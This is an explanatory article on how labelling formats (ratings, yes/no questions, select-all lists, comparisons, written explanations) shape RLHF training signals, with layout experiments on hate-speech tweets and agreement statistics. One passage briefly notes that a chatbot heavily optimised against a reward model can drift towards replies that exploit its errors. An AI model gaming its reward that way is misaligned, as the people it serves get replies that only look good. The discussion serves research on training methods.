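# Question design for human feedback: how ratings, yes/no questions, multiple-choice lists and written explanations shape the training signal

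## How does an answer to a labelling question become a training signal?

Human feedback, in the training of AI models, is people's judgement of what a model has produced. A developer shows people an item, such as a chatbot's reply or a record of what an AI agent did on a computer, and asks how good it is, whether it is harmful, or whether it is better than another item. The people who answer are called labellers. Developers use their answers to test models and to train them, and using them for training has larger consequences.

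The best-known way of training on such answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022. After pre-training on web text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. Developers can improve it by paying people to write good replies for it to imitate, but such replies are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or safety there is often no single correct reply. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, that developers collect judgements instead because people often find it much easier to compare two candidate replies than to write an ideal one.

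Comparison is only one way to collect feedback. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that researchers asked for comparisons (usually of two outputs, sometimes of as many as nine), yes/no answers and ratings on particular qualities, free-text comments, and direct edits. The question format consists of the kind of answer requested, the wording, the answer options, their order and the layout of the screen, all of which somebody chose.

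### One reply, five questions

Suppose a man with a sore back asks a chatbot what to take, and it tells him to take two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) every four hours until the pain goes. Each dose is normal, but taken round the clock the doses add up to twelve tablets a day, and the reply doesn't mention that the usual adult maximum is eight. One labeller who has noticed this problem might answer as follows under five formats.

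| Format | Question on the screen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How harmful is this reply, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely)? | 4 |
| Yes/no question | Is this reply harmful? | Yes |
| Comparison | Which is better: this reply, or one that gives the same dose and adds "no more than eight tablets in 24 hours"? | The second |
| Select-all list | Tick all that apply: dangerous medical advice, encouragement of self-harm, help with a crime, hateful content, none of these | Dangerous medical advice |
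| Written explanation | What, if anything, is wrong with this reply? | "No daily limit. He could take twelve." |

The labeller's opinion is the same in all five records, but the records differ a good deal. The comparison doesn't show that the first reply is dangerous, because the labeller would have given the same answer if that reply had only been long-winded. The rating and the "yes" show that the reply is harmful but not why. Only the written explanation mentions the missing limit, but it is also the hardest of the five to turn into a number.

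### From answer to loss

Training needs a loss, which is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the label. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this number. The model is usually a reward model, which developers typically build by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a score, r, for a prompt and a reply.

With ratings, the loss is ordinary regression. If the labeller gave the paracetamol reply a 4 and the model's output is 2.5, the squared error is (2.5 − 4)² = 2.25, and training moves the output towards 4. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on ratings of five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, with a separate output for each. Squared error treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but labellers may not use the scale that way.

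Yes/no labels train a classifier that outputs a probability p that the answer is "yes". The loss is −log p if the labeller answered yes and −log(1 − p) if the labeller answered no. For example, if the labeller calls a reply harmful, the loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this loss for models that predict whether a solution to a problem is correct, and a harm classifier works the same way. A select-all list is usually converted into one yes/no label per category, with a tick as 1 and an empty box as 0. An empty box therefore counts the same as a deliberate "no", even if the labeller stopped reading after the first tick.

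Comparisons need something else, because the labeller never gave either reply a number. The usual answer is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank sports teams. It makes the chance that a labeller prefers reply A to reply B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ, the logistic or sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%; a difference of 2 gives 88%. The loss for one comparison is

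−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

which comes to 0.31 if the chosen reply is already one point ahead and 1.31 if it is one point behind. Some developers also ask how much better the chosen reply is and put that into the loss.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result. A reward model trained only on comparisons can therefore rank two replies about paracetamol, but it has no score below which a reply counts as unsafe.

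In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) explain that the formula also assumes that every reply has a fixed true score, that each labeller perceives that score with a personal bias, and that the differences between these biases follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution. They also note how few comparisons each reply gets. On a public leaderboard where users vote between chatbots, 130 models were compared 1.7 million times, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model, whereas a reply in a training set is typically compared with one other reply, once. The reward model therefore has to estimate a reply's score from features of the text that it shares with other replies. Sun and colleagues prove that this can work, up to an added constant, given enough comparisons and some regularity conditions. They also argue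 that the Bradley-Terry model is not the only choice, because a reward model only has to put replies in the right order, and an ordinary classifier can do that too.

Written explanations can go into training as text. Wang and colleagues trained one model to generate the labellers' justifications and then state which response was better, using the usual language-model training loss. A team can also just read the explanations and use them to rewrite its question.

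### From scores to a chatbot's behaviour

Once trained, the reward model takes the place of the labellers and scores the chatbot's replies to new prompts. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

The scores only approximate what labellers would have answered, and a chatbot strongly optimised to raise them can drift towards replies that exploit the errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, training maximises the average reward minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's distribution of replies is from the starting model's. A larger τ keeps the two closer together. Direct preference optimization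 (DPO), a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

The penalty limits drift, but it does not correct errors in the labels. If labellers tend to overlook a missing dose limit when a reply is warm and fluent, the reward model will score warm, fluent replies highly whether or not they include the limit, and the chatbot will produce more of them.

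Leading developers now run many rounds of training, and much of the reinforcement learning uses rewards for things a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. They still use reward models for general preferences, since no simple program can check whether a reply about painkillers will lead someone to take too many. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, combined both kinds of reward, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

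### Order and amount

A comparison records which reply is better, which is ordinal information. Cardinal information also includes how much better it is. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the difference with two models and three prompts. Model B wins on two prompts through improvements worth 0.2 each. Model A wins on the third by removing a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. Counting wins favours B, even though A's one improvement is worth far more than B's two combined.

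Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm working from ordinal comparisons alone can always find the model that a developer would most prefer. Two developers with different priorities can produce the same set of wins and losses, so no amount of such data can tell them apart. I think this is compatible with Sun and colleagues' view that the right order is enough, because the two results concern different choices. Order is enough for picking the best of several replies to one prompt, but training changes one model's replies to every prompt at once, and some get worse as others improve. In a DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, 27% of the test prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with.

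The Bradley-Terry model estimates how much better one reply is than another from how often people choose each. But nearly everyone prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers correct health advice to dangerous advice, so the two improvements get about the same score. Ratings measure the size of an improvement only loosely. Whitfill and Slocum observe that a response rated 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1.

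### How far labellers agree

Developers usually collect several answers for at least some items and check whether they match. The percentage of matches is misleading when one answer is rare, and harmful replies usually are rare. For example, two labellers might judge the same 100 replies and each mark 10 as harmful, with only 5 in common. They also agree that 85 replies are fine, so their raw agreement is 90%, even though each marked only half of the replies that the other marked as harmful.

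Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would give:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates p_e by multiplying, for each answer option, the share of items to which the first labeller gave it by the share to which the second did, then adding the results. In the example, p_e is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each labeller had marked half the replies as harmful, the same 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

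Krippendorff's alpha is instead based on disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which comes to about 0.45 for the 100 replies above. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains that alpha works with any number of labellers, even when some skip items, and that on a rating scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Many teams regard a kappa above 0.6 as acceptable, but the same guide warns against using a fixed pass mark because no threshold is universal. When one label is much more common than the others, kappa can be low even if labellers rarely differ.

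### Opinion or policy

Low agreement is not always a fault. A developer who asks "is this reply harmful?" may want each labeller's own view, or may want labellers to apply a written policy, such as a rule that any advice on doses must state the daily maximum. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first descriptive and the second prescriptive labelling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In a small experiment, they had 60 labellers, in three random groups of 20, judge the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their kappa, in Fleiss's version for more than two labellers, was 0.20. A second group used detailed guidelines to answer whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and their kappa was 0.78.

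The third group of labellers saw the "criteria" wording and a short definition but no detailed guidelines, and their kappa was 0.15. Official-sounding wording on its own did not improve agreement, because people relied on their own views.

A pharmacist judging the paracetamol reply fits neither description very well, since whether the dose is safe is a matter of fact. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles for labellers, one of which covers this case. Labellers may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases ("Which best fits company policy?"). They may provide evidence, either about facts, as the pharmacist does, or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority to decide, as representatives of the public, in which case the natural question is whether the system should be able to produce the output at all. Agreement statistics are suitable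 when labellers extend the designers' judgement or provide evidence about facts. Coyne argues that there is no reason to expect labellers to agree when the aim is to find out what a population thinks, and that a team that discards their disagreement loses part of what it set out to measure.

### Repeating an answer, changing the question, being right

Test-retest consistency is how often the same labeller gives the same answer to the same item on a later occasion. It helps to explain disagreement between labellers, because two who differ but each repeat their own answers probably hold different views, while two who contradict themselves are closer to guessing. Labellers in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between them was low, with an alpha of 0.37 for overall similarity. When they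 rated pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. That is a lenient standard on a five-point scale, but the contrast with the low agreement between labellers is still striking. Few teams check test-retest consistency; *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported any measure of it.

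Both measures hold the question fixed, whereas design sensitivity is how much the labels change when the same items go through another reasonable format. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested this by having seven language models, instead of people, label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 versions of the task. The versions varied whether the two questions were asked together or separately, whether tweets came singly or in batches of six, and whether the model also had to state its confidence. The median kappa was 0.91 when the same version was repeated, but 0.76 between versions. Batching alone lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points. A team that only reran its own version would have seen high consistency and missed the effect of the format. Human labellers are also sensitive to format. Kern,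 Eckman and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *Annotation Sensitivity*, and their term also covers the effect on models trained on the labels.

Validity is whether the answers measure what the question was meant to measure, and none of the other checks can establish it. Harvey and colleagues note that labellers may agree while all misreading the concept in the same way. A hundred people who do not know the limit for paracetamol could all rate the reply to the man with the sore back harmless, repeat the rating a month later, give the equivalent answer under every format in the table, and still be wrong. Two partial checks are to test whether labels track something they should not, such as a reply's length or politeness, and to have people with the relevant knowledge review a sample. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also raises the possibility that some answers do not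 express a settled judgement at all.

These aims can conflict. A strict rule may get labellers to agree but still miss a danger that nobody thought to write down. Labellers might report that danger in response to an open question, but their answers may vary too much to train on. Developers need to find out which format gives a signal that is both consistent and useful for training.

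## What changes when labellers tick a list instead of answering one question at a time?

A reply can be harmful in more than one way. A chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose to the man with the sore back and insult him in the same message. A developer can ask labellers about both problems in one select-all list or about each on its own screen. The list takes fewer clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect that most teams use it. In their experiment, labellers who worked from a list reported the least harm.

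### Five layouts for the same tweets

In late 2022 Kern and colleagues recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. The labellers read definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, then judged up to 50 tweets each. In each layout, three people judged each of the 3,000 tweets.

One group saw a single screen per tweet with three options (hate speech, offensive language, neither) and could tick both of the first two. Everyone else answered separate questions about hate speech and offensive language. Some answered both questions about one tweet before moving to the next. Others answered one question for all their tweets, then went through the same tweets again to answer the other.

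Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model that researchers often use to classify text, separately on the labels from each layout. They tested each model on labels from all five layouts. The accuracy figures below average the share of "yes" labels and the share of "no" labels that the model predicted correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive |
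|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 26.8% | 51.6% | 0.690 | 0.772 |
| Tweet by tweet, hate speech question first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 0.704 | 0.792 |
| Tweet by tweet, offensive language question first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 0.681 | 0.802 |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% | 0.701 | 0.797 |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 0.696 | 0.794 |

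The highest hate speech rate is a quarter higher than the rate from the list. The layout is the most likely cause, since the tweets were identical and labellers were randomly assigned to layouts. But nobody knows the correct rate. Labellers may overlook harm when they use a list or report too much of it when they answer separate questions, and Kern and colleagues don't say which of the five layouts is best.

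They also took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and compared the layouts using Krippendorff's alpha. For offensive language, agreement between the list and the other layouts was 0.63 to 0.66, compared with 0.70 to 0.74 among the others. For hate speech, every pair of layouts fell between 0.48 and 0.60. Different people labelled the tweets in each layout, and two groups of three people would disagree about hate speech even if they used the same layout. The experiment had no second group on the same layout, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from the layouts themselves.

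Comparing the trained models is less noisy because each one learned from 6,750 labels, which partly averages out the quirks of individual labellers. The four models trained on separate questions agreed closely about which test tweets were offensive, with alphas of 0.86 to 0.90. The model trained on the list agreed with them less, with alphas of 0.68 to 0.75. The effect of the list therefore persisted after training for offensive language, but the list model did not stand out in this way for hate speech.

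Kern and colleagues found that models had no advantage on test labels from the layout they were trained on, even though the two sets of labels might share the same quirks. Some layouts produced test labels that were harder to match, whatever the training data. When the test labels came from the list, models scored below average on offensive language but higher on hate speech than they did with any other layout. A low accuracy score may therefore reflect the test questions rather than a weakness of the model.

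### Why a list collects fewer ticks

Survey researchers have studied such effects for decades, but Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position* that few AI researchers have any training in collecting data. In a well-known example, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Questions about opinions are more sensitive to changes in wording than questions about facts.

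The problem most often suspected with select-all lists is satisficing, which means stopping at a good-enough answer instead of weighing every option. A labeller who ticks "hate speech" has already said something true about the tweet and may move on without considering the next box. Kern and colleagues cite a 2019 Pew Research Center report on this, *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*. A forced yes/no question for each category prevents labellers from leaving any category blank, though they can still answer carelessly. Yes/no questions also take more clicks, and some people lean towards "yes" whatever the question, which is another reason not to treat the higher rates from this format as the true ones.

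Satisficing probably isn't the whole explanation. Hate speech came first on the list, so labellers who stopped after one tick should mainly have missed offensive language. Yet the list also produced the lowest rate of hate speech labels. Kern and colleagues suggest that seeing both categories together may lead people to focus on the difference between them, which psychologists call distinction bias. A labeller comparing the two may tick only "offensive language" for a tweet they would have labelled as hate speech if asked about that separately.

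The instructions may have contributed. They defined offensive language as language that does not meet the requirements for hate speech, which implies that no tweet can be both, and then gave an example of a tweet that was both. Every labeller read this, but the contradiction is more obvious when the two boxes are side by side. "Neither" was also a shortcut, because one click dealt with both categories. The data can't separate these explanations. Kern and colleagues write that they should have included a sixth layout with the list reversed to show how much the order mattered.

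Fatigue complicates the comparison between the other layouts. Labellers who went through their tweets twice applied whichever label came second less often. The rate for hate speech was 33.5% when it came first and 31.8% when it came second, and the rates for offensive language were 59.0% and 54.4%. The labellers may have been tired or bored, or their first judgement of a tweet may have influenced the second. But fatigue is a poor explanation for the low rates on the list, because those labellers saw at most 50 screens and everyone else saw up to 100.

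### When one answer leads to another question

*Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment on how the structure of a hate speech task affects its labels. According to the slides *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), 1,007 people each labelled the same 20 tweets. Some picked the single best category from a list of hate speech, offensive language and neither. Others first answered whether the tweet contained hate speech, and only those who said "no" were then asked about offensive language. The rest started with offensive language, and only those who said "yes" were then asked about hate speech.

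Kern and colleagues found that labellers using the list called 41.3% of tweets hate speech and 40.0% offensive. When labellers answered one question at a time, starting with hate speech, the figures were 46.6% and 35.4%. When they started with offensive language, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. Labellers therefore marked 82% of tweets as either hate speech or offensive when the hate speech question came first, but only 73% when the offensive language question did.

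Laziness would produce this pattern. For labellers who were asked about hate speech first, "yes" finished the tweet and "no" led to another question. For those who were asked about offensive language first, "no" finished the tweet. In each case the quicker answer became more common. Survey respondents who notice that an answer triggers more questions sometimes avoid giving it, and the doctoral thesis *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) discusses this "motivated misreporting" as a risk in labelling too. A team can easily avoid this misreporting by asking every question regardless of earlier answers. Another possible explanation for the pattern is that starting with the milder category changes how people think about the more serious one.

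### The tweets that came before

Labellers also judge an item against what they have just seen, which psychologists call a contrast effect. In the slides by Eckman and colleagues, people called a set of moderately hateful tweets hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful ones and 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. That gap of 18 percentage points is more than twice as large as any difference between the layouts in the later experiment. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), where people scored how subjective texts were, one labeller reported feeling more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row, and tending to give the following texts lower scores.

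The standard remedy is to show each labeller the items in a different random order. This stops the order from pushing a particular item's labels in one direction, but each labeller's answer still depends on what came before, so part of the bias becomes disagreement between labellers. The Estonian team used random orders and suspected that this explained some of the differences between its labellers. Beck notes that random order is also hard to combine with active learning, in which the model being trained picks the next item to label. If the model picks a run of borderline or extreme items, labellers will judge them against one another.

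In a follow-up study that Beck summarises, labellers became slightly less likely to call a tweet hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

### Categories that exclude each other and categories that overlap

Kern and colleagues took their tweets from an older dataset but dropped its rule that labellers must choose between hate speech and offensive language. They found the rule too restrictive and too difficult for labellers. Exclusive categories prevent labellers from forgetting to tick a second box, but a labeller who sees two problems can report only one. A model trained on the answers then learns that the unreported problem is absent.

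In most lists of harms, the categories overlap. For *BeaverTails*, a dataset of prompts and chatbot replies, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 paid labellers judge prompt-and-reply pairs against 14 categories, such as privacy violation, self-harm and child abuse. Labellers could tick any number of categories, and they often ticked certain ones together. "Discrimination, stereotype, injustice" had a correlation of 0.41 with "hate speech, offensive language". Labellers also ticked both "violence" and "non-violent unethical behavior" for the same pair, because the violence category also covered incitement and detailed instructions for crimes.

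A reply counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of the 14 categories. Labellers agreed on this overall verdict 81.7% of the time. About 55% of the labels were "unsafe", which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.63. Both figures measure agreement only on the verdict, so if one labeller ticks "privacy violation" and another ticks "financial crime" for the same reply, they count as agreeing even though they chose different reasons.

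Ji and colleagues then showed the verdict to people who ranked several replies by harmlessness, and required them to rank every safe reply above every unsafe one. If the first labeller overlooked the only category that applied, the harmful reply would be marked safe and ranked above every reply marked unsafe. Labellers could flag a verdict they thought was wrong, which offers some protection.

### "Unsure", "neither" and "both equal"

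For the DICES dataset, researchers at Google and two British universities asked about each harm separately. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, describe how people in the United States judged 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. After checking that the conversation was comprehensible, each labeller answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy. The options were "no", "yes" and "unsure". (A companion set of 990 conversations used 24 questions.)

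A labeller's record for a conversation counted as unsafe if any answer was "yes", unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe only if every answer was "no". After the team removed careless labellers, about 60% of the records were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Errors under this rule make an item look less safe than it is, whereas someone who hurries through a list leaves boxes empty and makes the item look safer. Each of the 16 questions is a chance for a mistaken "yes". If a labeller wrongly says "yes" 2% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a harmless conversation has a 28% chance of being marked unsafe (1 − 0.98¹⁶). Even so, the DICES labellers were more lenient than Google's safety experts. The experts and the majority of labellers disagreed on 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of those cases the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe".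 Separate questions evidently don't ensure that ordinary labellers will notice what specialists notice, or regard it as harmful.

An "unsure" answer can mean at least two things. A labeller may know the facts about the paracetamol reply and consider it borderline, which is information about the reply. Or they may not know how many tablets are safe, which is a reason to ask a pharmacist. The yes/no loss doesn't naturally accommodate either, so developers can drop the answer or train the model towards a probability of 0.5, which makes sense only for borderline cases. BeaverTails labellers also reported how certain they were, so developers at least have a usable label as well as a record of the doubt.

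Labellers who don't know the answer will guess if there is no "unsure" option, and their guesses look the same as considered answers. But adding the option may lead labellers to choose it whenever a decision takes effort. Half of the groups in the 2022 tweet experiment had a "don't know" option, but Beck, who led that study, still describes its value as unclear three years later.

When a labeller ticks nothing on a select-all list, they may have found that nothing applied or skipped the item. A "neither" or "none of these" box separates the two cases, but it doesn't help once the labeller has ticked another box, because the remaining empty boxes are as ambiguous as before. Beck also recommends such a category, or "other", when designers cannot list every possibility, so that labellers don't have to put unexpected cases in categories that don't fit.

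Comparisons can include a "both equal" option, but Wang and colleagues left it out of HelpSteer2-Preference and made labellers choose. A labeller who sees no difference between two replies then has to pick one more or less at random, and the Bradley-Terry loss treats that choice as a real preference. If the reward model had correctly given the replies equal scores, training would push the scores apart. Over many similar pairs, these errors should cancel out unless labellers break ties by some irrelevant feature, such as length or position on the screen. The reward model then learns to reward that feature.

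A developer who does allow ties can train on them by averaging the loss for the two possible choices:

−½ log σ(r_A − r_B) − ½ log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart, so training on a tie pulls the scores together. Discarding ties would be simpler for many teams, but it loses the information that two quite different replies were equally good. As with "unsure", labellers may be tempted to choose a tie because it is the easiest answer to a hard comparison.

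### Do AI labellers escape these effects?

Developers now give much of this work to language models, which don't get bored and have no reason to save clicks. Reiter and colleagues tested whether the format still affects these models' labels, using the same 3,000 tweets as Kern and colleagues. The seven models they tested repeated their own labels less often when the task changed than when it stayed the same. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the version of the task.

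The models labelled the same tweets as people, so their results can be compared. Across the five layouts shown to people, the standard deviation was 3.3 percentage points for the share of tweets labelled offensive and 2.7 for the share labelled hate speech. For the models, across the six versions that did not also ask for confidence, the standard deviations were 4.6 and 5.1 points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times as large. These ratios are only a rough guide because people and models were given different sets of versions.

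Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points. For the models, it raised that share by 2.7 points when offensive language came first. Reiter and colleagues conclude that human results cannot predict how a model will respond. That may be right, but this comparison doesn't establish it, because the models never had a select-all list. Their instructions required them to label each category explicitly, even when the label was "not offensive" or "not hate speech". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether language models also under-report when they can leave boxes empty.

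The models did not all move in the same direction. Judging tweets in batches of six cuts the cost by about 76%, but it raised the hate speech rate for three models and lowered it for four. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, was the most erratic. Batching lowered its offensive rate by 20 points and raised its hate speech rate by 11. GPT-5.4, the newer of the two OpenAI models, was steadier, and no single change moved either of its rates by more than 3.6 points on average. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) likewise found that the largest of their five models was the steadiest in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* Better models seem to reduce the problem, but even GPT-5.4's usual label changed for about 14% of the tweets in at least one version.

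Li and colleagues made the same changes to the instructions for people and models, which makes the comparison fairer. Ten people rated each text under each version. Replacing the answer options shifted the answers of both people and models, while typing errors and reversed options affected the models more. Reversing the options still significantly changed people's ratings of offensiveness. Their experiment is close to the one Kern and colleagues wished they had run, but it used a rating scale instead of a select-all list.

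### What a confidence score can and cannot flag

In half of the versions, Reiter and colleagues asked the models for a confidence score from 0 to 100%. If the models reported low confidence for exactly those labels that another format would change, a team could keep the confident labels and check the rest. The researchers conclude that the scores cannot replace a test of several formats, but their data are more favourable to the scores than this conclusion suggests.

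They first grouped labels by stated confidence and measured the gap between each group's confidence and its actual rate of agreement. If a model's stated confidence is 90% and it gives the same label 80% of the time on another version of the task, the gap is 0.10. The average gap was 0.05 to 0.06 for agreement with another version of the task, slightly smaller than for a repeat of the same version, and 0.16 to 0.22 for agreement with an individual human labeller. So a model's stated confidence is a fair estimate of how often it will agree with itself, but people will agree with it less often than that.

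They also tested whether low confidence identified the tweets whose labels changed. A randomly chosen tweet with a changing label had lower confidence than one with a stable label 93% of the time for GPT-5.4, but only about 70% of the time for GPT-4o-mini on offensive language. Guessing would give 50%. A team could find many of its unstable labels this way with the stronger model, but would miss a lot of them with the weaker one.

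The scores fail as a substitute because they themselves depend on the format. Presenting tweets in batches lowered the models' average confidence about offensive language by 6.6 points, so a cut-off of, say, 85% would keep different tweets in each version. A low score also shows only that a label might change, not that the way the team asked has shifted a whole set of labels towards "offensive".

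Asking for a confidence score also changes the label. When the models had to state their confidence, the share of tweets they labelled offensive rose by 2.3 percentage points, and the share they labelled hate speech fell by 1.0 point. Li and colleagues found that the same request also significantly changed people's ratings of offensiveness.

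## Should labellers score one response or compare two?

A developer has to choose whether labellers score replies one at a time or compare them in pairs. Comparisons are very common in chatbot training, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to their simplicity and how naturally they fit formulas such as the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers who collected both kinds of answer have come to different conclusions about whether comparisons also give better labels.

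### Strict and lenient labellers

People use rating scales differently. Suppose two labellers score replies to the man with the sore back from 1 (very poor) to 7 (excellent). Both prefer the reply that states the daily limit, but one is strict and the other lenient.

| | Reply with the daily limit | Reply without it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict labeller | 3 | 2 |
| Lenient labeller | 6 | 5 |

If one person scores both replies, the better one gets the higher score. But labellers often share the work. If the strict labeller scores the better reply and the lenient labeller scores the worse one, the better reply may get a 3 and the worse one a 5. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to give two extra points for leaving out the limit.

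A comparison avoids this problem. If a labeller's leniency adds the same amount, b, to both scores, it disappears from the difference:

(r_A + b) − (r_B + b) = r_A − r_B

The choice also stays the same if a labeller spreads scores widely or bunches them together, because neither habit changes which reply is better.

Developers can instead correct the ratings by standardising them, which means subtracting each labeller's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of that labeller's scores. The strict labeller's average is 2.5, so the 3 is above average. The lenient labeller's average is 5.5, so the 5 is below average, and the 3 now correctly ranks above it. But this only works if each labeller gives enough scores and everyone rates a similar mix of items. A labeller who happened to get mostly dangerous replies would look strict.

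Ratings make it possible to compare replies to different prompts. A labeller would struggle to say whether a reply about paracetamol is better than a poem, but can rate both for helpfulness. Ratings can also show that both replies to a prompt are bad. If two replies about paracetamol both leave out the daily limit, an ordinary comparison still produces a winner, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like it.

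The reward models differ in the same way. Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons for HelpSteer2-Preference. Their rating model's scores usually stayed between 0 and 4, the range of the labels, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Their best comparison model's scores ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on a set of test responses, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A developer who wants to discard every training example below "mostly helpful" therefore needs the rating model.

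### What badly calibrated ratings still contain

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that scores can hold useful information beyond the order in which each person ranks the items, even if nobody knows how each person uses the scale. Many researchers have concluded the opposite. The paper's simplest case has two items and two reviewers, each of whom scores one item chosen at random. It assumes only that each reviewer's scores go up as quality goes up, however strict, lenient or erratic the reviewer otherwise is in using the scale.

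Nobody scores both items, so no single labeller's scores show which is better. For the two labellers in the table, picking the item with the higher score means always picking the lenient labeller's reply, and that choice is right half the time. Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule can guarantee better odds than a coin toss. Collecting more reviews and comparing the means or medians doesn't guarantee better odds either, because every new reviewer may use the scale differently.

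A rule with some randomness in it does better. It picks the higher-scored item with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores:

P(pick the higher score) = ½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

If the strict labeller gets the better reply, that reply scores 3 and the worse one scores 5. With a gap of 2, the rule picks the higher-scoring reply about 83% of the time, so it is right only about 17% of the time. If the lenient labeller gets the better reply, that reply scores 6 and the worse one scores 2. The gap is now 4, and the rule is right 90% of the time. The two cases are equally likely, so the rule is right about 53% of the time overall. This is better than chance because the gap is wider when the lenient labeller has the better reply, and the rule picks the higher score more often when the gap is wider.

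An advantage of three percentage points is small, and the rule loses accuracy when labellers use the scale the same way. If both labellers were lenient and gave 6 and 5, picking the higher score would always be right, but the randomised rule would be right only 75% of the time. Wang and Shah also extend the result to ranking many items when each reviewer scores two of them, and there too the scores are more useful than the order alone.

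The theorem doesn't show that labellers should give ratings instead of making comparisons. Wang and Shah were writing about conference reviewing and similar careful work. They explicitly excluded quick online tasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings and rankings are often easier to give. A lot of labelling is closer to those quick tasks. Simple corrections for differences between reviewers can also make results worse in practice. Wang and Shah quote the program chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who tried such corrections and generally found them "significantly harmful".

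### Are comparisons more consistent?

The cleanest recent test of the two formats is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings. Each expert specialised in one of three categories, such as landscapes, and judged the 50 paintings in that category on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. They rated each painting from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs, with ties allowed.

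The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons produced more agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

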